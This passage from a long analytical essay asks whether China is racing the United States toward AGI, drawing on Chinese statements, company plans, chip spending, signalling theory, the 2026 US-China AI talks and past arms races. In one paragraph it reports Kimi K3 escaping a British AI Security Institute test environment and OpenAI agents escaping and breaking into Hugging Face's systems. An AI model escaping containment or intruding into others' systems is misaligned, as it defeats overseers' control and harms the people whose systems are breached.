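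Other contributors to the DigiChina forum took the speech more seriously. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, saw it as part of a small but real change, because such speeches used to mention safety last or not at all. She linked the change to the progress of Chinese models, which had made the dangers less remote. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China expected more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies could publish. If she is right, the speech will eventually lead to obligations for Chinese companies, but the rules will be better evidence of those obligations than the speech.

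In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay warning that American models, such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, could endanger China's critical information infrastructure. He called for much stronger AI security. According to Catherine Thorbecke's column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026), Chen was most concerned that deepfakes and influence campaigns could damage social stability, then about cyberattacks, and did not mention human extinction. Chen is clearly afraid of American AI, and fear of a rival contributes to a race. But he was worried about what American models can already do, and a country can respond to that by protecting its networks without hurrying towards AGI.

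Thorbecke wrote that China had dismissed that month's American warnings about extinction as "fearmongering". But two months later, the party's theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, published an article warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). Sheehan called it the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The article appeared days before Xi met President Trump in Shenzhen, so Beijing may have meant it for foreign readers as well as party members.

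The *Qiushi* article makes no commitments and does not call for slower development, and some readers may take it as the journal's view rather than the leadership's. Its translation is also uncertain, because some Chinese readers understand the phrase for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of intelligence. In April the same journal had published *Seizing the Commanding Heights of the Intelligent Era* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026), which placed China in the first tier of AI powers, at a "critical window". Party members who read both articles would have received roughly the same message that American executives have been giving Congress, that AI is a great opportunity but might also kill everyone.

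Some Americans find such statements encouraging. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects them, including a warning from Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang in January 2025 against "reckless competition among countries". MIRI wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, so it had reason to include hopeful statements and leave out competitive ones. Ding was also speaking to foreigners, at Davos. At a Politburo session three months later, Xi urged his colleagues to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI.

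Fear of losing control can also lead to opposite policies. ChinaTalk's Believer argues that nobody would worry about AI threatening human survival unless they thought very powerful AI was possible. Believing it is possible could make Chinese leaders more willing to accept limits on AI, but Aschenbrenner expects the same belief to start an all-out Chinese effort. The statements of 2026 therefore make it harder to claim that Beijing has never thought about superintelligence, though they don't show how Beijing will respond to it.

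### What the companies want

Chinese companies have been much more open about their ambitions. In February 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, said the company's "ultimate goal" was AGI, which he described as AI able to perform more than 80 percent of human capabilities. He reasoned that AGI would create the world's largest industry because wages make up half of the world's output. By September he was calling AGI a certainty and artificial superintelligence the ultimate goal.

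Wu also has an idea of how to get there. According to Qian, Wu thinks AI trained only on existing data can never get far beyond what people have already expressed. He expects AI to collect new data as it spreads through the physical world, and thinks it could use them to improve its training and eventually its own design. The plan suits a company that sells cloud computing, because every step requires customers to use more computing. Wu therefore has a reason to exaggerate, but also a commercial reason to spend the money.

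Jamestown cites Wu's words as a sign that the party-state now sees AGI as attainable and necessary. But Wu runs a company, and other Chinese executives disagree with him. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, has said that the best current AI is "far from AGI". Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, thinks China should concentrate on practical problems and leave the Americans to pursue AGI. An analyst who took Ren's opinion as the party's would reach the opposite conclusion.

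The smaller laboratories are more united in pursuing AGI. "Our destination is AGI," said Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek. Yang Zhilin, who runs Moonshot AI, called it "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years". ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) reports that Yang spoke at AGI-Next, a Beijing conference, in January 2026, along with leading researchers from Alibaba and Tencent. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, co-hosted the conference. Its founder, Tang Jie, has said that the company needs to plan for AGI and aims to lead the world.

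Two of these companies have since shown that they can build very good models. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 to coincide with the conference where Xi spoke, and DigiChina's editors thought the timing looked coordinated. In August the model escaped from a test environment run by Britain's AI Security Institute. After OpenAI agents escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, Hugging Face said it had used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to investigate because American models were too restricted to be as much help.

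These successes are better evidence of ability than of aims, because a company that only wanted to sell subscriptions would also want a model as good as Kimi K3. The companies' stated plans are stronger evidence of their aims. Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, "a very plain idea". In American laboratories, recursive self-improvement is the leading theory of how to reach superintelligence. The writer jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence, though Wu's speech is an obvious exception.

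Many Chinese researchers also imagine a slower route to AGI than American researchers do. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Z.ai, describes a "brain" that gets hands and feet, acts in the world and learns from the results. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) found that leading state-funded institutes were exploring this kind of embodied AI as an alternative path to AGI. Robots have to move through real rooms and factories, so a cycle of improvement that depends on them would take much longer than one in which software rewrites software.

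Qian does not think this should reassure Americans, because Chinese laboratories may be doing what Americans call recursive self-improvement without using the name. In September 2025 the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, reported that its system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days, and presented the work as support for the government's AI Plus plan. MiniMax, which other Chinese companies regard as purely commercial, said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80 percent of its new code. Automating programming is useful whatever a company thinks of AGI, so its employees could work towards AGI for years without believing in it.

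### Money and chips

Spending is harder to fake than enthusiasm. ChinaTalk's debate compares Chinese and American commitments as they stood in 2024 and early 2025.

| Who | What the money is for | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Cloud and AI hardware, over three years from 2025 | $17.5 billion |
| Bank of China | The whole AI industry, over five years from 2025 | $28 billion |
| Google | Capital spending in 2024 | $52.6 billion |
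| Microsoft | Capital spending in 2024 | $75.6 billion |
| Amazon | Capital spending in 2024 | $77.8 billion |
| Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project | Computing for AGI, as planned | $100 billion |

The three established American companies together spent almost 12 times as much in 2024 as Alibaba planned to spend each year. The comparison is rough, because the American totals include things like Amazon's warehouses. The Bank of China's money was meant for robots, biomanufacturing and new materials as well as AI models. These figures are nearly two years old and predate Kimi K3. They show that the Chinese effort was much smaller when ChinaTalk made its judgement, but not how large the gap is now.

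The two characters in the debate explain the gap differently. The Believer thinks China would have built enormous clusters if American export controls had not blocked its access to the chips. The Skeptic answers that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but scattered them among many small data centres that were often partly idle. On this account, China lacked anyone who believed in AGI strongly enough to bring the chips together.

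The spread of chips across companies is better evidence of the government's aims than of the companies' aims. No company can use a competitor's chips, however much it believes in AGI, but Beijing could order companies to share. It had not done so on a large scale by early 2025, which suggests that it either did not want one giant project or did not think it worth the disruption. Qian adds that the chip shortage may have shaped what Chinese researchers want. A company that lacks the chips for the American route to AGI has good reason to adopt a theory in which robots and factories matter more. A larger supply of chips might then change China's aims as well as its abilities.

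### What each reading explains badly

ChinaTalk's Skeptic made the stronger case in April 2025, but that case is weaker today. The Skeptic relied on party newspapers to show that officials meant something ordinary by "general" AI, and those newspapers now discuss superintelligence and human extinction. The Skeptic also dismissed AI Plus as "AI + literally anything but AGI", which doesn't explain why state-backed laboratories can use it to justify research on AI that improves itself. The argument about money and concentration holds up better, because officials can change what they say without building more data centres.

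Jamestown's theory can explain why the five-year plan mentions AGI and why so many local governments had already done so. It explains less well the small sums and the industry ministry's 1,024-chip projects, which look odd for what Jamestown calls "a top-priority project". The theory is also hard to test, because if advanced research and AI in factories both count as pursuing AGI, almost anything Beijing does with AI will fit. To be useful, the theory would have to predict something that China would do if it were committed to AGI but not if it were interested only in economic growth.

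The Wire China has published both sides. Its 2025 article *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* calls the escalating race to AGI a "powerful, yet misleading narrative". The full headline adds "but U.S. companies are", which compares a country with a group of companies. The article's claim is better supported as a comparison of governments, since DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai look a good deal more like their American competitors than the headline suggests. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found no Chinese Manhattan Project, which is evidence about the government, and a good chatbot from Moonshot doesn't contradict it.

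Readers would make the opposite mistake if they took the 2026 article in The Wire China as a judgement on Beijing's aims. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 show that Chinese laboratories are working at the frontier, but Mueller's fast follower would also need laboratories close to the frontier to make use of what the Americans discovered. One would expect excellent models both from a country that wants to reach AGI first and from one that is content to arrive six months later and sell the result more cheaply.

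The events of 2026 have made some versions of the claim that China is not racing out of date. It is no longer reasonable to say that Chinese companies aren't trying to build AGI, or that the leadership has never considered what happens if AI gets out of control. It is still reasonable to say that Beijing has no crash programme to reach superintelligence first, because none of the public plans or speeches describes one or sets aside money for it. It is less clear whether the companies are racing in the strict sense. They are certainly hurrying, but they may be afraid of the Americans or of other Chinese laboratories.

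## Whether a rival's intentions can be known and believed

Even if the specialists settled their disputes about the evidence and agreed that Beijing has no plan to reach superintelligence first, someone who holds the structural view could object that a government with such a plan would hide it. The first disagreement between the two views is therefore about whether Washington can learn enough about Chinese aims through patient study to act on what it finds.

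### Rosato's case for pessimism

Sebastian Rosato, a political scientist at the University of Notre Dame, has argued that great powers cannot be confident of one another's intentions. He defines intentions as a state's plans to threaten or use force over the medium to long term. He made the case in the article "The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers" (winter 2014/15) and summarised it in a Belfer Center policy brief, *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (2015).

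Only a handful of people know such plans, even in a democracy. Those people want to keep the plans secret, face little pressure to reveal them, and can lie if asked. A rival therefore has to infer the plans from other evidence.

A state might judge a rival's intentions by what kind of country the rival is, but Rosato doubts that this helps. Historians who have read the archives still argue about whether Imperial Germany and the Soviet Union wanted safety or domination. A country that wants only safety may decide to get it by destroying a rival. A shared ideology does not guarantee peace either, since Germany fought four powers in the First World War that Rosato counts as fellow liberals. He also thinks democratic leaders who want to use force can usually get their way.

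A state might instead judge a rival by its conduct. Rosato replies that great powers rarely disarm much, because disarming could leave them exposed and make them look weak. They need a mixture of weapons, and governments at the World Disarmament Conference of 1932 could not tell the offensive ones from the defensive ones. In his view, bodies such as the League of Nations asked so little of their members that joining did not prove much. A country's past behaviour is a good guide only if its leader, goals and circumstances stay the same.

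An aggressive government may also want to look peaceful so that its rivals relax, and a peaceful one may want to look dangerous to deter attack. But Rosato thinks these problems are small compared with predicting the future. New leaders may take over, or current ones may change their plans because of a new technology. He concludes that "great power conflict is destiny" if China's rise continues.

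### How sure does a government have to be?

Charles Glaser, Andrew Kydd, Mark Haas and John Owen replied to Rosato in *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (2015), published in the same journal as his article. Haas and Owen are known for arguing that governments judge one another partly by ideology. Even if they are right, that is little comfort in the case of the United States and China, whose ideologies are far apart. Glaser and Kydd have both argued elsewhere that a state's actions can change a rival's mind. Glaser wrote in 1997 that a state's military build-up can convince a rival that the state is more dangerous than the rival had thought. If actions can increase suspicion, they should sometimes be able to reduce it.

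Even if Rosato is right that governments are never confident of a rival's intentions, it doesn't follow that they should always assume the worst. Whether they should depends on how much confidence they need, and the threshold in the earlier assurance game was only two-thirds.

Rosato's argument gets stronger as the stakes rise. In that game, holding back while China races is worth 0 to the United States. If it were worth −20, because China would gain a decisive advantage and use it ruthlessly, Washington would have to be about 96 percent sure of Chinese restraint before holding back. No specialist could honestly claim to be that sure. Rosato's pessimism therefore matters most to people who already believe that AI could give one country a decisive advantage, which Fearon doubts.

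Rosato defines intentions in terms of plans such as using force, which a few leaders can keep to themselves until the day they act. A secret decision to build superintelligence first would soon require data centres that are hard to hide, so the intention that matters most in an AI race may leave more evidence than those Rosato considered.

Rosato gave a fuller answer to the optimists in a later book, *Intentions in Great Power Politics* (2021). He examined five relationships in which great powers supposedly trusted each other:

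- Germany and Russia in Bismarck's time
- Britain and the United States from 1895 to 1906
- France and Germany in the 1920s
- Japan and the United States in the 1920s
- the Soviet Union and the United States at the end of the Cold War

Rosato found that in every case the two sides stayed acutely uncertain about each other and competed for security. In a mostly admiring review, *Sebastian Rosato, Intentions in Great Power Politics*, Irfan (2023) asks how the intentions of several individuals add up to the intentions of a state. This question is difficult to answer for China, where the Politburo, the armed forces and the companies may want different things.

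According to Irfan, Rosato thinks Britain stopped competing with the United States because it lacked the resources, not because it trusted the Americans. That supports Rosato's claim about trust, but it also shows that a great power may stop competing with a rival it doesn't trust. An American who noticed in 1900 that the British were overstretched could have predicted their restraint without knowing their intentions.

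### Gestures that are hard to fake

If a peaceful government cannot prove its intentions by describing them, it may be able to send a costly signal, which is an action that a hostile government would lose too much by imitating. Only some kinds of loss make the signal credible, as a small example with the payoffs from the earlier games shows.

Suppose Washington would prefer joint restraint but thinks China is equally likely to be content with restraint or greedy. Either type of China gets a payoff of 4 from joint restraint, but racing alone would give a content China 3 and a greedy China 5. With only a 50 percent chance that China is content, Washington will race. China will race in response and get 2.

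Before that happens, Beijing can make a gesture. If the gesture persuades Washington to hold back, a content China will hold back too and get 4, a gain of 2. A greedy China will race alone and get 5, a gain of 3. A greedy China would therefore sacrifice more to win Washington's trust, so a gesture that required the same sacrifice from both would not show Washington which one it faced.

Now suppose the gesture is to break up China's biggest cluster of AI chips and spread the chips among factories and hospitals. A content China loses only 1 by doing this, because it wanted AI in its factories anyway. A greedy China loses 4, because the cluster was its best chance of getting ahead. A content China will give up 1 to gain 2, but a greedy China will not give up 4 to gain 3. So if Washington sees the cluster disappear, it can conclude that China is content. The gesture fails if Beijing can secretly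 put the cluster back together a month later, because a greedy China then loses very little by making it.

Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, worked out when such gestures succeed, and he developed the theory in his 2005 book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*. His main result is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to cooperate. In his model the gesture is itself an act of cooperation. A state that makes it may lose something if the other side takes advantage, but may lose nothing if both cooperate.

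For example, suppose two countries play the game twice with the same payoffs, and each thinks there is a 45 percent chance that the other is content. If both hold back in the first round, each concludes that the other is content and is willing to hold back again. If either races, both race in the second round. The table shows a country's expected payoff over both rounds if content countries hold back in the first round and greedy ones race.

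| | Holds back in the first round | Races in the first round |
|---|---|---|
| **Content country** | 4.70 | 4.45 |
| **Greedy country** | 5.15 | 5.35 |

Each country does best by behaving as the other expects, so the first round reveals which countries are content. With only one round, a 45 percent chance that the other side is content would have been too low for anyone to hold back. With these payoffs, reassurance works only if that chance is between 40 and 50 percent. Below that range, content countries would not dare to hold back. Above it, greedy countries would start to hold back in the first round so that they could exploit the other side in the second.

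The first round must also be worth at least half as much as the second. Otherwise no level of trust makes this arrangement work, because a greedy country will give up a small prize to win a large one later. This is a problem for anyone who wants to build trust through small steps but believes that superintelligence would be decisive. Most early gestures are small compared with a prize that large, unless they reduce a country's ability to win it.

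Kydd accepts that two peaceful states can end up in a spiral of hostility, but he thinks most spirals involve at least one state that really is untrustworthy. In *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested his model in laboratory experiments and found strong support for the direction of its predicted effects. But their players were not responsible for anyone's survival, and a president might be less willing to take the first risk.

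### Which gestures could work in AI

A government gives up almost nothing by making a speech in favour of human control over AI, so a greedy government can give the same speech as a content one. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, talk still sometimes prevented an arms race, but only because some governments gained by admitting that they were tough. A leader who says only what foreigners want to hear gives them little evidence of what the government intends.

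*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Sam Altman told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again. A company that delays a powerful model loses sales, but outsiders can usually see only that it has not released the model. It could be using the model privately to speed up its own research, so a delayed release is a weak signal about a race to superintelligence.

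Admitting failures would reveal more about a government's intentions. A government that promptly told its rival that one of its AI systems had escaped would embarrass itself and expose a weakness. Letting foreign experts test its best models before release would be stronger evidence, and opening its largest data centres to inspectors would be stronger still. A government counting on a secret lead would be especially reluctant to do any of these things.

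Washington could demonstrate its own sincerity, at some sacrifice, by letting China buy better chips. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) calls chips the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in their talks about AI. But selling China better chips would strengthen the rival whose intentions are in doubt. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, recommends talks on extreme risks but rejects any deal that trades chips for Chinese promises about safety. In such a deal, the United States would give China computing power and might get little more than promises in return.

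### What leaders actually look at

Kydd's model assumes that governments notice a costly signal and interpret it correctly. In *Knowing the Adversary*, Yarhi-Milo examined whether they do. She studied British judgements of Nazi Germany in the 1930s and the Carter and Reagan administrations' judgements of the Soviet Union. She drew on more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, and on interviews with former officials.

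She compared three accounts of how governments judge a rival:

- They look at costly actions, such as signing a binding treaty or invading a neighbour.
- They look at changes in the rival's military strength.
- They pay selective attention, so leaders and intelligence agencies look at different things.

The selective attention explanation fitted the cases best. Leaders relied on their personal impressions and on evidence that matched their own theories of how the world works. Intelligence agencies relied mostly on the rival's weapons, which they had spent years learning to count.

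The Carter case shows how open to interpretation a rival's actions can be. In June 1979 the Soviet Union signed the SALT II treaty, which limited each side to 2,250 missiles and bombers, and late that year it invaded Afghanistan. Both actions required sacrifices from the Soviet Union, but they suggested opposite intentions. Yarhi-Milo argues that Carter and his two main foreign policy advisers weighed such evidence according to their own beliefs, while the intelligence agencies concentrated on Soviet military power.

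She chose her other cases partly because the rival accounts should have explained them easily. Germany rearmed at an unprecedented rate in the 1930s, so the British should have judged it by its growing strength. The Americans should have judged the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev by his gestures in the 1980s, which involved great sacrifice. Selective attention still explained the evidence better across the three cases.

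If the same is true today, an American who already distrusted Beijing might dismiss even an expensive gesture, explaining the broken-up cluster as a trick or a sign that China was short of electricity. Specialists on China might interpret it better, but a president may not listen to them. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A* (2016) reports Yarhi-Milo's view that leaders rely heavily on meeting each other and often ignore their own experts. American intelligence agencies, meanwhile, might infer China's aims by counting its chips.

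Yarhi-Milo did not try to establish whether the leaders or the agencies judged their rivals correctly, so her work doesn't show whose judgement to trust. She also studied only Western democracies judging undemocratic governments, because those governments' archives are too thin to study how they judged their rivals. Chinese leaders may judge American intentions quite differently.

### Checking instead of trusting

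Verification can help with some of these problems. The greedy China described earlier gets 4 from joint restraint and 5 from racing alone, so it may be tempted to cheat on an agreement to hold back. If inspectors catch it early, the United States will race too, and China will get 2. With a 50 percent chance of early detection, cheating is worth 3.5 on average, so even a greedy China should keep the agreement. In this example, any chance of early detection above one-third is enough.

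Washington does not need to know whether China is greedy in this case, because China's best choice is the same either way. Verification also helps with Rosato's problem that intentions can change in the future. If a new leader in Beijing decides to race, either the inspectors will notice or the government will have to expel them, which would also warn Washington.

The more racing alone is worth to China, the more reliable inspection has to be. If it were worth 20, the chance of early detection would have to exceed 89 percent. Detection must also come early enough for the United States to catch up, which might mean within a few weeks if AI systems were improving themselves.

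AI is harder to check than Cold War missiles were. Satellites could photograph a missile silo, which had no civilian use, but they cannot show what a data centre is computing. A trained model is a computer file, so a country could show inspectors one copy and keep another. Better software may let a country do more with the same chips, so a limit on chips that works this year might be too loose the next. Singer points out that a model can change even after it has passed its tests and been released, as developers update it and users discover new abilities.

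Inspectors who looked closely enough to answer these questions would also see the kind of secrets Vaynman and Volpe worry about. For the same reason, Singer thinks the two governments could compare ways of testing models but should not reveal how they get a model to disclose sensitive data. The largest data centres are probably the easiest place to start, since they need a lot of power and specialised chips that are hard to make.

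According to Roytburg, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed to the Security Council in September that governments start with small agreements everyone could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then build systems to verify each other's commitments. That order makes political sense, but the ban would be hard to verify because a small team might break it with one model and an ordinary-looking laboratory.

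### What the leaders said and did in 2026

President Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at three meetings in 2026, which are a useful test of these ideas. At their Beijing summit in May, they agreed to restart the official talks on AI that had lapsed after a single round in Geneva in 2024. According to Fudan University, Trump said on the way home that they had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a protocol to stop "non-state actors" from getting hold of powerful models. A government planning to race would want to keep such models from terrorists as much as a peaceful one would, so agreement on this is very weak evidence of either side's intentions.

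Xi came to Washington in September. According to Roytburg, Bessent had met Vice Premier He Lifeng that week for what China's commerce ministry called the first dialogue on AI, and had proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. On the morning of the summit, Trump posted that he wanted to leave "super intelligence", his preferred name for AI, "exactly where it is", and that China wanted the same. Hours later, Xi said beside him that AI development must always be under human control. An analyst in Beijing trying to work out what Washington wanted would have had as much trouble as Rosato predicts an American would have in studying Beijing.

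The two governments then announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not say what would count as an incident. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) calls the technology AI throughout. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

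Accounts of the November meeting in Shenzhen differ more. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on minimum guardrails for AI safety. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not take major military action on its own. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, mentioned neither agreement. It reported only that Xi wanted more communication and coordination to guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, and that Trump wanted more cooperation on super intelligence.

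The military promise goes further than one from 2024, in which Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the new promise will work. An outsider cannot easily tell whether an officer considered a strike or just pressed a button when the computer recommended it. Either government could also keep the promise and still race to superintelligence.

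Both governments gave up more through their decisions about chips than through these statements, although neither made those decisions mainly to send a signal. Around the time of the May summit, Washington approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each, or roughly 750,000 in all. This would have been a large concession if China had received the chips, although the US government was to take a share of the revenue and Nvidia's best chips remained off limits. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions, including those on Chinese customers who rent chips in overseas data centres. Anyone in Beijing who had taken the May approvals as a sign of lasting American goodwill had reason to reconsider within six months.

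China's response to the H200 offer may be the most informative act of the year. Bessent said in November that Chinese orders had been scarce because China was trying to build its own chips. A government desperate to reach superintelligence within a year or two would have had strong reason to accept 750,000 good chips on almost any terms. China gave up that computing power instead, a sacrifice that suggests it is not in that much of a hurry.

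It is weaker evidence about China's long-term aims. Fudan University explains that the chips had to pass through the United States for testing, which made Chinese officials worry about tampering and hidden access. If China expected a long race, it might reasonably refuse to depend on chips that its rival could sabotage or cut off.

Some former American officials think the talks are worth having even if they produce no agreement. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, as saying that talking is how Americans "get visibility into where China is going". The Geneva talks support her view even though they failed. Singer writes that Beijing sent foreign policy experts to meet the Americans' technical ones, so Washington could learn about Beijing's priorities from whom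 it sent as well as from its complaints about export controls.

Rosato would answer that the few people who know China's real plans are unlikely to reveal them in a meeting. That is probably true, but technical talks can show what the other side has worked on, which is harder to fake than a stated policy. Singer mentions that the Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark found its results similar to his company's. Designing such tests takes time and skilled people, so they are better evidence of Chinese concern than speeches about human control.

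Chu also said that talks help Americans understand China's weaknesses and how to exploit them. A Chinese official who read her remarks would have a good reason to send diplomats again rather than engineers.

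## What earlier arms races show

American officials cannot read the minutes of the Politburo's discussions of AI. For earlier arms races, governments have opened many of the secret records and some of the people involved have talked, so historians can compare what a country feared with what its rival was doing and see whether learning the truth changed anything. The United States built an atomic bomb because it feared a German one, and a large missile force because it feared a Soviet one. It also gave up biological weapons, while the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own programme.

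### The German bomb

Scientists including Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard urged the United States to develop an atomic bomb because they thought Nazi Germany might get one first. In *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022), Belfield and Ruhl call the result a "mistaken sprint". In June 1942 Hitler decided against an all-out effort. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, and the German physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the materials and workers for other weapons. German research continued, but according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*, it never became a large industrial programme like the American Manhattan Project.

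An account published by the Federation of American Scientists (1994) claims that British atomic scientists learned by the summer of 1943 that Germany would not get a bomb, but made little effort to tell their American colleagues, who did not accept what they did hear. Firmer evidence came in November 1944, when the Alsos Mission, an American intelligence team, searched captured offices in Strasbourg. Its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, found documents showing that Germany had no atomic weapons and was far behind in reactor research. Goudsmit noted that this was eight months before the first American test, in a passage quoted in the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*.

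Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, had joined the atomic bomb project to deter Hitler from using such a weapon. Once it was clear that Germany had given up on building one, he asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls the reasons other scientists gave for staying. The most common was curiosity about whether their calculations would prove correct. Some hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others worried about their careers. Rotblat thought most were content to let somebody else decide how to use their work. CERN Courier notes that few people at Los Alamos questioned whether to continue, although it was common knowledge that Japan lacked the resources to make a bomb.

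The Manhattan Project outlived the fear that started it, but that alone doesn't support the structural view, because curiosity and career worries would have kept scientists working without any rival. Rotblat's account of a dinner in March 1944 is better evidence. He recalled General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, saying that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was writing some 40 years later and did not vouch for the exact words. But if he understood Groves correctly, Groves already had a rival to replace Germany before the Alsos Mission reached Strasbourg.

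Someone who holds the specialist view would point out that Hitler decided against racing for the bomb in the year the American sprint began, so a well-placed spy could have reported his decision before Washington had spent most of the money. By 1944 the project was using 0.4 percent of American output. Belfield and Ruhl think the scientists were right to push ahead in 1942, given how little they knew, but that better intelligence could have reduced the need for the project. They add that without the project, the Soviet Union could not have stolen its secrets and built its own bomb so quickly.

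Fredrik Lundberg, a reader of their article, pointed out that the Allies had other ways to stop a German bomb, such as winning the war first or sabotaging the German programme, as they did by attacking Norway's production of heavy water, a reactor material. So even if Washington had been right to fear a German bomb, it would have had more than one possible response.

### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. American intelligence agencies soon predicted that the Soviets would have hundreds of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could reach American cities in about half an hour. Time's *The Coming Missile Gap* told the public to expect 400 to 500 Soviet missiles by mid-1963, against 200 to 250 American ones.

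The secret estimates for 1961 got smaller as the year approached. The figures below come from State Department records and the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), an internal study by Howard Stoertz.

| Date of the American estimate | Soviet ICBM force expected around mid-1961 |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 500 missiles |
| February 1960 | 140–200 launchers |
| June 1961 | 50–100 launchers |
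| September 1961 | 10–25 launchers |

Even the last figure was too high. Belfield and Ruhl quote Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear adviser, who wrote that the 1961 estimate put the Soviet force at exactly four ICBMs, against about 40 American ones. The declassified text, in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, gives a range of 10 to 25, but Stoertz confirms that analysts later lowered it. The missile gap was in America's favour.

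American analysts made this mistake because they guessed at Soviet plans with very little evidence. They could follow Soviet missile tests, but they couldn't see the factories or search most of the places where bases might be. They reasoned that bases could exist even without firm evidence of them. They then assumed a large and steady build-up, because the Soviet Union seemed able to manage one and they thought ICBMs would be very valuable to its strategy. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged them by talking up the competition. The CIA consulted 40 outside advisers on missiles in 1958 and 1959, but this did not correct the error. In a draft briefing in February 1961, Sherman Kent, who oversaw the estimates, admitted that the evidence on missile numbers was "fragmentary and equivocal" and that he would have preferred not to give numbers at all.

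By September 1961, American analysts had concluded that Soviet leaders decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of their first ICBMs, which were powerful but cumbersome, and to wait for a better model. Moscow had put far more effort into shorter-range missiles. It had 250 to 300 launchers for these, most within range of Western Europe, and the Americans had counted them about right. But they wrongly assumed that Moscow was in just as much of a hurry to threaten the United States. An American who sees China investing heavily in AI and concludes that it must be pursuing superintelligence might be making a similar mistake.

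Spy satellites settled the question. The first successful mission, in August 1960, reduced the uncertainty, and another in late 1961 provided definitive proof, according to Day's *Of myths and missiles*. Good evidence did not persuade everyone at once. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer spying for the West, reported that the Soviet ICBM programme was in difficulty. His material contradicted expectations so sharply that it had no immediate effect on the estimates, according to the military history website Weapons and Warfare, though analysts also had reason to doubt him. The US Air Force, which was to operate the new American ICBMs, rejected the September figures. Its intelligence chief insisted that the Soviets already had about 50 launchers and would have about 250 by mid-1963.

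The American build-up continued after the gap had vanished. Early in 1961, when politicians were still arguing about the gap, Time's *The Missile Gap Flap* reported plans for a total of 500 Minuteman missiles. By September 1967 the United States had 1,000 of them, about 600 long-range bombers, and 41 Polaris submarines carrying 656 missile launchers, according to the *“Mutual Deterrence” Speech* by Robert McNamara (1967), then secretary of defense.

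McNamara's explanation resembles that of the adviser who tells the official that Chinese aims don't matter. McNamara did not think the Soviets were seriously trying to gain the ability to destroy America's nuclear forces in a first strike. But he said the question was in a sense irrelevant, because the United States would keep its power to retaliate "whatever the Soviet Union's intentions or actions". According to another Weapons and Warfare article, he also admitted that the Soviets had few ICBMs when he took office in 1961. But they had the factories and skill to build many more, and Washington was unsure what they intended, so it built Minuteman and Polaris as insurance.

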